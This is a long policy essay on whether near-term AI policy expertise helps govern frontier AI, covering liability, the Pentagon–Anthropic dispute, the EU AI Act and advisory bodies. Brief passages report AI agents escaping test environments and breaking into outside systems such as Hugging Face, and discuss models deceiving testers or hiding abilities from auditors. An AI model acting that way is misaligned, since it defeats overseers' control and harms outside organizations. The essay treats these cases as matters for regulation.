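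Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without bearing the full cost. Ordinary liability also doesn't require officials to know in advance which precautions work. The near-miss scheme has less of this advantage, because courts would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that hasn't happened.

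In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil is highly confident in his account of existing American law, which he says other scholars contest only at the margin, but he calls his proposed remedies much more controversial. Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, introduces him as a scholar who works mainly on climate change law and policy, and he did not come to the subject through driverless cars. His career suggests that a good grasp of general doctrine matters more than experience with AI products, though it is only one example.

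### AI liability in 2026

Legislators have mostly adjusted ordinary accident law instead of adopting anything like Weil's plan. The European Commission dropped its proposed AI liability directive in 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. Courts can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

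A California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, relies on civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A penalty of that size may persuade a company to publish a document, but it is trivial compared with the cost of a $500 million precaution.

Some of the best-known American lawsuits over chatbots concern suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia pursue product liability claims against Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and argued that he had broken its terms of use.

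Both cases raise questions of defect, misuse and causation, which a product liability specialist would know well. But the harm in each is far smaller than the defendant's assets, so neither case tests the part of the law that fails in a catastrophe.

### How a government buyer sets terms

A government agency buying an AI system can write its own terms, while most people who use a chatbot accept the company's. The agency usually publishes what it needs and the clauses a seller must accept, compares offers, and signs a contract. If the product falls short, the agency can withhold payment, and American agencies can normally end a contract whenever that is in the government's interest.

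In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies in memo M-25-22 to protect government data in their AI contracts and avoid becoming dependent on one vendor. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, then drafted a standard AI clause under that memo, as *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* explains.

The March 2026 draft would have required sellers to give the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI for "any lawful Government purpose", and it would have overridden their commercial terms, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) reported that the draft would also have barred systems from refusing to answer because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

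Baker Botts, a law firm, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that its AI supplier complied with the whole clause, even though it bought model access under click-through terms it couldn't negotiate. A specialist in government contracts would see this problem quickly, because holding a small seller responsible for a large supplier is an old difficulty in the field.

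GSA acted on some of the complaints. Its June draft dropped the sweeping licence, protected trade secrets, and gave sellers written notice and a chance to fix problems before GSA ended a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that the final language included changes industry groups had requested and would take effect on October 19. GSA issued the language as a deviation, an authorized departure from existing regulations, so that agencies could use it before the formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the procedure.

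In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the final clause combines notice of model changes with access to the successor model and tests that the buyer runs itself. These terms matter because a new model can give different answers to the same questions. Suppose an agency has spent months checking that a chatbot explains disability benefits correctly. Sixty days' notice that the old model will be withdrawn is of limited use unless the agency can test the new one on the same questions before then. A procurement specialist can secure the notice period, but someone who understands both benefits and language models has to write the questions.

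### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The largest procurement dispute over frontier AI was about who decides what a model may do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how it began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout this period.

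In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do for surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

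Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later noted that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Five days later, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about new contract language.

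There is a serious argument for the Pentagon's position. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a technology the military depends on. Michael also said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its restrictions, but that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get one, which no commander would want to do during an operation.

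Two courts then reached opposite results under different statutes. On August 27, the district court struck down the designation made under a 2010 law. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin held that openly insisting on a contract term was not sabotage, and that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public views.

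On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law at issue covers manipulation by "any person" and does not mention an adversary. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority also accepted the Pentagon's fear that overly restricted models might shut down during an operation.

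Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and Morse thought the full court would probably grant one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, GSA has kept buying from Anthropic, and in late October it expanded their agreement to give federal agencies a 40% discount on usage charges (Wilkinson, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026).

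### Would a procurement specialist have helped?

Ordinary procurement knowledge would have helped Hegseth a lot. The simplest way to deal with a vendor whose terms he disliked was to stop buying from it, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The 2010 law required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work. The district court found no such explanation in any of his six letters to congressional committees. Pentagon rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. A careful contracting officer could have caught both mistakes without knowing anything about AI.

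But experience of buying conventional software could have been misleading. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might change or disable Claude during a military operation. That worry is sensible for software that its maker can update remotely, but according to evidence the government didn't rebut, Anthropic could not alter a model once it was on the Pentagon's systems. It would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before use.

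Testing can't settle everything either. Government lawyers argued that AI models are too large and opaque to evaluate like physical hardware (NPR, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). At the appeal hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). But the government conceded in the district court that this is true of every frontier model, so opacity is a better reason for caution about all of them than for excluding one, unless the buyer has a particular reason to distrust that vendor.

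Another mistake is to treat permission in a contract as control over the model. On the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic's two prohibitions existed only in the contract. The company could not enforce them technically or see what users asked, so it might never have found out if the military had broken them. But an "any lawful use" clause would not have made Claude perform every lawful task, because Anthropic also trains its models to refuse some requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into such refusals with the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's needs.

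Procurement specialists also couldn't say whether Claude was reliable enough to choose targets. With help from people who could test that, they might have written a compromise in which the ban on autonomous weapons lapsed once a model passed agreed trials. The ban on mass surveillance would have been harder to settle this way, since Anthropic objected partly to what the law allowed. Any agreement would also have bound only one supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Congress would have to pass a law to restrict military uses of AI from every supplier.

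## Where does near-term policy knowledge stop applying?

A careful contracting officer could have caught the Pentagon's mistakes over Anthropic because the dispute was still between a buyer and a seller. Most near-term policy knowledge concerns cases like this, where one company offers a product and someone else decides whether and how to use it. How much of it stays useful depends on whether powerful AI keeps reaching people this way, and well-informed people disagree about that.

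In the 2020 essay, Dafoe described three views of advanced AI, any of which might prove partly right. On the superintelligence view, the main worry is an AI agent vastly more capable than people, perhaps because it rapidly improved itself. Dafoe thought that the more likely this is, the more sense it makes to concentrate on the few groups that might build such a system, and on their safety expertise and culture. A specialist in laboratory security or emergency powers might have a lot to tell those groups, while a specialist in hiring law would have little.

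On the ecology view, many AI systems exist side by side, some like agents and others more like services or companies. Ordinary law would apply to many of their dealings. If one company's AI purchasing agent agrees to a terrible price with another company's AI sales agent, a court has to decide whether the deal is binding. Contract lawyers have long dealt with human agents who exceeded their authority.

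The third view treats AI as a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity. Near-term knowledge should be most useful under this view, since existing institutions do much to shape the outcome, but some of it would still not apply. Dafoe points out that the combustion engine led to urban sprawl and to blitzkrieg, and that it is hard to blame any one person or group for either. Liability lawyers look for a defendant and auditors for a fault in the product, and in such cases there may be neither. Dafoe also thought that better sensors and analysis of satellite images could upset the balance between nuclear powers. Someone advising on that risk would need to understand deterrence, but may never have worked on AI policy.

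Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) describe another indirect route to disaster in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates harm from automated decisions. In their example, human rights violations erode democracy, eroded democracies fail to coordinate, and without coordination they can't deal with existential threats. If this is right, someone who has spent ten years on unfair welfare software has also been working on a long-term risk. Loi and colleagues call the route about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI, but they don't estimate how likely any of its steps is, and all of them have to happen.

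### Is AI a normal technology?

The journalist Derek Thompson wrote in 2026 that the most urgent arguments about AI policy are fundamentally about whether AI is "normal". The word comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, and they expect AI to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, which makes it transformative AI by the usual definition. They disagree with people who expect superintelligence soon about how fast the change will come and where governments can influence it.

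Narayanan and Kapoor restated their argument that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. A new capability has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations and laws have to adapt. Each step takes time, however good the model is. American air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so policy should concentrate on deployment. Most near-term specialists already work on deployment.

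The best-known opposing account is *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same month by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own programming and then its own research, and progress speeds up until the company has superintelligence within about a year. A few executives and officials make the decisive choices over a few months. A regulator who waited for a product launch would miss most of these events. Even so, in one of the scenario's two endings the president uses the Defense Production Act to move computing power from rival companies to OpenBrain, which would require someone who knows what that law allows.

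By mid-2026 the group judged that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tries to predict when the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimates that AI already makes programmers at the top companies twice as fast, and he puts the milestone at 20 times as fast. Measured as the gain over working without AI, that is an increase from 1 to 19. If the gain doubles every five months, reaching the milestone takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

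The answer depends heavily on the starting speed-up. METR measured speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, though it thought these were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The same calculation gives about 44 months starting from 1.04, and 13 months starting from the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in an April 2026 survey. Disagreement about how useful AI is now, which should be measurable, therefore moves the date by about two and a half years.

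The group's largest error in the scenario was about how much the public would be thinking about AI, at least on the survey it had chosen. It had also expected China to merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, but saw no sign of this. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor say Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions were very good on technology but mostly wrong on its social effects. People who forecast AI well can apparently still be poor at forecasting what governments and voters will do about it, which is a reason to involve someone with policy experience.

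Narayanan and Kapoor have also weakened their claim. In 2025 they argued that their account would hold even if AI could improve itself, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July, Narayanan (2026) defended the account only "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as self-improvement. He also said people should take self-improvement seriously, though he still thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* expresses more concern, warning that AI able to build its own successors might make it harder for people to stay in control.

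That same summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computer systems during testing. These incidents are evidence against the claim that risks arise only at deployment, but weaker evidence against the broader argument, since the damage was limited and the victims' own security still mattered. In a joint statement in late 2025, the two groups had agreed that transparency, auditing and reporting would help whichever of them was right. An adviser can therefore work on these measures without settling the dispute, but would still have to decide whether the rules should apply to products or laboratories.

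### How the EU's AI Act left out general-purpose models

The European Union faced this choice while writing its AI Act. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. It placed strict requirements on "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit scoring and policing, and few on most others. It had no rules for models with many possible uses.

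The Commission had taken much of this structure from EU product safety law, which covers products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, whose makers know what they are for. Sorting by use also seemed sensible for AI, because the same face-matching software can unlock a phone or pick out a suspect. This approach kept the regulatory burden off harmless applications, and the Commission hoped that rules about uses would last longer than rules about particular techniques.

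But a large language model has no single intended purpose. OpenAI's GPT-3 had been available to selected customers for ten months when the proposal came out. If a bank built a credit-scoring tool on GPT-3, it would have to meet the high-risk requirements, although only OpenAI knew what was in the training data. A model that could help with cyberattacks would not count as high-risk, since nobody sells a model for that purpose.

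The Future of Life Institute pointed out the gap in its 2021 comments on the draft. That November, Slovenia, which was chairing the negotiations between member states, proposed text that mentioned general-purpose systems but left their developers largely free of the law's duties. France reversed this approach the next spring. In December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the member states agreed that general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk ways should meet some of the high-risk requirements, with the details to be decided later.

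The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and wrote duties for the models themselves, whatever people used them for. By then, near-term researchers also wanted such duties. In April the AI Now Institute, which works on the social harms of AI, had argued in a brief with Timnit Gebru and others that developers shouldn't be able to escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. In November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules with codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups, but the negotiators reached a deal in December.

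Under the final law, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and give the companies that build on it the information they need. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's list of risks includes threats to fundamental rights as well as the dangers named in the code of practice.

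People who had thought about very general AI for years noticed the omission early, when it was still easy to fix. Researchers who worked on present harms also had a good reason to notice it, because of cases like the bank's. But fixing it required people who understood EU product law, since the new duties had to fit a statute built around providers, markets and technical files. The fix might have been much weaker without ChatGPT.

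The original approach still suits the problems it was designed for. From December 2027, some organizations must assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). AlgorithmWatch has been developing tools for such assessments, and a specialist who knows how a welfare office makes decisions is the right person to carry one out. This duty begins 16 months after the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, even though those rules were an afterthought.

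### When a model escapes before release

The Commission gained that power on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's (2026) *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The first hard case had arrived a few days earlier. An agent running on two OpenAI models had compromised the model-sharing website Hugging Face, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

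According to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, OpenAI's agent had escaped from its testing environment, and in a separate incident an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. It wants to know, among other things, whether the companies run models in environments the models can't escape.

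Some lawyers think the law doesn't cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exemption is familiar from product law. A carmaker can crash prototypes on its own track because the danger to the public normally begins when it sells the car. But an AI agent with internet access can do harm while it is still being tested.

As *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the law defines such testing as a deliberate trial of how a system performs its intended purpose outside the laboratory. Presumably no developer intended a system to break into Hugging Face, so the break-in probably doesn't count. The AI Office has a better argument under another part of the law, which requires developers of the most capable models to reduce risks from a model's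 development as well as its sale and use. That argument would be stronger if any of the models involved was already on sale in Europe.

So regulating at the point of sale doesn't work here, though reading statutes closely matters a great deal. Other fields of near-term policy have better models than product law. Governments license nuclear plants, inspect laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and require chemical plants to have emergency plans, whether or not anything has been sold. A factory inspector might therefore have asked in 2021 what happens if an AI system does damage before it is finished.

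### What else strains the usual methods?

Models that deceive their testers undermine the assumption that a product that passes a test will behave the same way in use. Regulators faced this problem when Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and cut pollution until it was over. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Someone who worked on that case would know to compare test results with real use and to gather evidence that the manufacturer doesn't control. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software, so prosecuting them could deter others, whereas a model might behave well only under test without anyone at the company knowing. Fines would still give the company a reason to look for this behavior, but not a way to detect it.

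The Commission is already seeking information on claims that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor, Uuk reports. Better access for outsiders would help assess those claims. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers the same access as an employee, with no right for Anthropic to veto what they publish, according to Linford (2026) in *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight*.

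Legislation can also be too slow for AI. More than five years passed between the Commission proposing the AI Act and gaining its first powers over general-purpose models. Tests written into a statute today will probably be useless by the time anyone can enforce them. The usual remedy, which environmental and financial regulators have used for decades, is to put a broad duty in the law and the details in something easier to change. The AI Act does this with its code of practice, and the Commission can also adjust the 10^25 threshold without passing a new law. Experience of drafting such clauses should carry over well, but an adviser's sense of how much time there is to consult everyone probably won't.

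Near-term regulators also tend to learn from large numbers of cases. A road safety agency can compare crash rates across dozens of car models and millions of drivers, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and one bad accident could matter more than all the others combined. Bank supervision is closer to what frontier AI would need. American supervisors keep permanent teams at the largest banks, read their internal documents and question their managers. Even this can fail. Supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank but didn't get them fixed before it collapsed in 2023. The EU is still some way from supervising AI developers this closely. In a recent open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners and researchers complained that the law's most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about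 computing use and test results.

Rivalry between states weakens the EU's main source of power, companies' desire to sell to its 450 million people. Foreign militaries aren't trying to sell there, and the AI Act exempts military and national security systems anyway. The EU also needs other governments to agree, and the United States has resisted international rules. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Finland, Norway and 20 other countries have called for an international body to monitor AI safety, with the EU's support, while President Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax". A specialist in product rules would be poorly prepared for negotiations over military AI, where each side has to check whether the other is keeping its word. But getting 27 member states to accept one definition of "AI system" is useful practice for the part of the job that involves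 building agreement between governments.

### When specialists in AI don't know the law

People who know a lot about advanced AI and little about government make the opposite mistake. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't. The letter didn't explain how to measure "more powerful" or which agency could issue the order, and no American agency clearly had the authority. A lawyer would have asked about both. Without those details, even an official who agreed with the whole letter had no order to sign. The letter did get people talking about the risks, which was part of its purpose, and the companies would probably have ignored a better-drafted one too.

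In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. An arms control specialist would have questioned the timetable, because governments founded the agency in 1957 but the treaty that obliged most countries to accept its inspections only came into force in 1970. Anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years therefore also needs a plan for the period before inspections begin. The agency's inspectors also track uranium and plutonium, which are much harder to copy than the computer files that make up an AI model.

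California's SB 1047 is a more instructive failure, because it came close to becoming law. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk, co-sponsored the bill in 2024. Early versions required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not enable a catastrophe and to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. They also would have created a new state agency. Opponents told programmers that they could go to prison. In August, when the opposition was already well organized, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, dropped the perjury clause and the agency and replaced the unfamiliar standard with "reasonable care", which courts have applied for well over a century.

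Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Poor drafting was at most part of the reason, since Wiener is a lawyer and technology companies lobbied hard against the bill. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in a high-risk setting. The European Commission reasoned the same way in 2021, and Newsom's objection had the same weakness. A year later he signed the lighter SB 53, which also covers models based on their size.

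## Who is asked for advice now that governments are dealing with powerful AI?

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three scholars what California should do instead. President Trump has given four officials a similar job for the whole country, and none of them made a career in AI policy. If near-term AI policy were a common route to advising on powerful AI, its specialists should appear regularly on bodies like these.

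### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced his "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, 2026, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its chair. Clayton had spent most of his career as a corporate lawyer, and he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, from 2017 to 2020. He had held the intelligence job only since the summer, according to *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026).

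The three vice chairs also came from law and business. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had led its negotiations with Anthropic. *Emil Michael*, his official Department of War biography, credits him with helping to create Uber's self-driving car unit while he was chief business officer there. He also sat on a Pentagon advisory board and helped write its recommendations on procurement. So Michael had worked with an ordinary AI product and with government buying, two of the subjects that newcomers to AI policy often study. But he knew the product from the company's side, and despite his procurement experience, he wrote a risk assessment on Anthropic that Pentagon rules assigned to another official.

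Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources department. According to OPM, he previously helped build the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and chaired the industry's trade association. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The FTC lists his earlier jobs as solicitor general of Virginia, chief counsel to Senator Mitch McConnell and clerk to a Supreme Court justice. All four leaders have law degrees.

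The task force has until mid-February 2027 to answer some large questions, because adopting its charter on October 15 started a 120-day deadline, Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Under the charter, it must plan for AI-enabled threats while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the companies' September accord, and Michael is building a system for AI companies to report breaches and other incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force has no budget or legal authority, but its leaders already run agencies that have both.

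Clayton's earlier work probably helps with part of this. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Kupor and other officials believe outside audits and reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law. As a former securities regulator, Clayton knows what happens when a company misleads its investors about an audit. This knowledge applies to frontier AI, but it came from finance, and it wouldn't help Clayton tell whether a model had hidden its abilities from the auditor.

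Agreement with the president may have mattered as much as knowledge. A few days before the announcement, Clayton had publicly rejected a coordinated slowdown of AI development that the heads of several AI companies had supported. Kupor told Curi that there was "no daylight" between Trump and anyone else on the need to win.

### Whom does the task force consult?

Trump promised that the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Kupor planned to start with the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries, and expected Clayton to keep in touch with the intelligence agencies. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also have seats on the task force (Carter, *Trump announces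 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The outside advisers are Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state who began as a scholar of the Soviet military, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI czar.

A specialist in bias in hiring software would most likely reach officials through a public interest group. Officials may then treat the specialist as one more interested party, like a church or a power company, rather than as an expert whose judgment they need.

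The task force may also find it awkward to consult some of the people who know frontier models best. Ferguson's agency is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing nonprofit METR over AI agents that escaped from their test environments, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). METR has more experience than almost anyone at independently checking a frontier developer's safety claims, but its staff might reasonably want a lawyer present when speaking to a task force that has Ferguson as a vice chair.

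The task force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of outside experts who advise the White House, for a report on the risks of AI. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) lists the 13 people Trump had appointed by March. Nearly all were current or former chief executives of technology companies, and only one, the physicist John Martinis, was a university scientist. In Trump's first term, eight of the council's 15 members were university scientists and two were chief executives.

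The March list included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. Their companies are three of the six that signed the September accord, so they have been asked to assess risks from products they profit from. They know a lot about how companies build and sell AI, but nobody on the list was a specialist in biosecurity, which is a third of the assignment. The council can have up to 24 members and the White House had promised more appointments, so later members could fill that gap.

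Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and co-chair of PCAST with Sacks, comes closest to having taken the near-term route. According to Stanford HAI's *Michael J.K. Kratsios*, he designed the first national AI strategy during Trump's first term. He then worked for Scale AI, which supplies training data, and returned to government with Trump in 2025. Stan reported that Kratsios also attended the task force's December meeting with the six companies to agree on dates for their audits.

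Earlier AI policy work clearly didn't hurt Kratsios's career. But the 2019 strategy was mainly about research spending and American leadership, not harm from existing systems. His contacts also seem to have depended on one president, since he left the White House when Trump lost and came back when Trump won.

### What happens when governments choose differently?

Newsom's three scholars were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for work on image recognition; Jennifer Chayes, a mathematician and computer scientist at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court who runs the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. None of them specialized mainly in near-term AI policy, though Li had helped found a Stanford institute that worked on it. To help write their 2025 report, they brought in several people who did specialize in it, including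 Deborah Raji and Rishi Bommasani.

The European Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Marietje Schaake, who led the work on how companies should manage risk internally, had spent ten years in the European Parliament, where she worked on digital rights and export controls on surveillance technology. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of the group on assessing risks, had studied arguments over bias in a predictive policing tool in Chicago. Both had worked on present-day harms and were now helping to write rules about chemical weapons and loss of human control. Others, including Markus Anderljung of GovAI and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, had come to those dangers directly rather than through work on present-day harms.

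Counting the seats on such bodies overstates the evidence they offer, because some people sit on more than one. Bommasani was a vice-chair for the European code as well as a lead writer of the California report. Bengio is also on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members. Anyone could apply to the panel, the secretary-general proposed a list, and the General Assembly approved it in February 2026 over the objections of the United States. Most members are AI researchers, but the panel also includes the journalist Maria Ressa, who won a Nobel Peace Prize and has campaigned against online disinformation. No country can have more than two members, so an applicant's chances depended partly on nationality.

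Britain and the United States hired differently for their AI safety institutes because they needed people who could build an organization quickly. The British institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had called for a slower race toward "God-like AI" in the *Financial Times* two months before his appointment. Its first director, Oliver Ilott, was a civil servant who had worked in the prime minister's office and on the response to COVID-19. 80,000 Hours now advises newcomers to get roughly this kind of general government experience.

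Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, is a better example of someone whose near-term work led to a job on frontier AI. As an economic adviser in the Biden White House, she worked on the parts of its 2023 executive order on AI that dealt with competition, privacy, workers and consumers. In early 2024 she took charge of the institute, which tested models for dangerous capabilities. She had worked on AI policy only briefly before that, so her career isn't evidence that a decade of such work would have been worthwhile.

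Governments therefore do turn to people from near-term policy when they want detailed rules or a testing program. They less often choose them to lead a body whose main job is to settle disputes between cabinet members. The careers of Schaake and Kelly show that work on rules or testing can also lead to senior positions.

### Five careers

Elham Tabassi, who had led work on NIST's AI risk framework, became the American institute's chief technology officer without leaving NIST. Other prominent advisers started in fields further from AI policy. Ben Buchanan's first book, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), examined why governments that break into each other's networks for defensive reasons can appear to be preparing an attack. Two governments racing to build powerful AI could misread each other in a similar way. Buchanan joined CSET, the Georgetown think tank, and in 2020 wrote a paper that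 explained AI to national security officials in terms of algorithms, data and computing power. He joined the White House the next year and became its special adviser on AI. His knowledge of cybersecurity was directly useful, and he had spent about two years learning to apply it to AI.

Jason Matheny trained in public health and worked on biosecurity before he joined the intelligence community's research agency, which he later ran. He published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007, more than a decade before he founded CSET. He moved to the White House in 2021 and became head of RAND, a large policy research institute, in 2022. Matheny built credibility on other subjects first, as the career advice recommends, but those subjects were pandemics and intelligence, and he was already worried about the largest risks when he worked on them.

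Allan Dafoe studied the causes of war, then founded the research group that became GovAI, and now leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Jade Leung took the most direct route, without first spending years on near-term issues such as hiring software or driverless cars. She wrote her doctoral thesis at Oxford on who would govern AI, helped to build GovAI, worked at OpenAI, and became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute and later the prime minister's adviser on AI.

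| Body or person | Earlier field | Role in powerful AI | Route in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force leaders | Law, technology business, venture capital | Coordinate US policy | President picked his own officials |
| PCAST, March 2026 | Mostly running technology companies | Write a risk report | President appointed them |
| California report's leaders | Computer science, mathematics, law | Advised on frontier AI law | Governor asked them |
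| Leaders of the EU code | AI research, law, politics, AI governance | Drafted the code | AI Office selected them |
| UN scientific panel | Mostly AI research | Assesses risks and benefits | Open call, then a vote |
| Ian Hogarth | Technology investment | Chaired the British institute | Government appointed him |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Economic policy, including AI | Directed the US institute | Moved from the White House |
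| Elham Tabassi | Measurement and standards | Technology chief, US institute | Rose within NIST |
| Ben Buchanan | Cybersecurity | White House adviser on AI | Think tank, then White House staff |
| Jason Matheny | Public health, biosecurity | White House technology official | Intelligence research, then a think tank |
| Allan Dafoe | International relations | Governance at Google DeepMind | Founded a research group |
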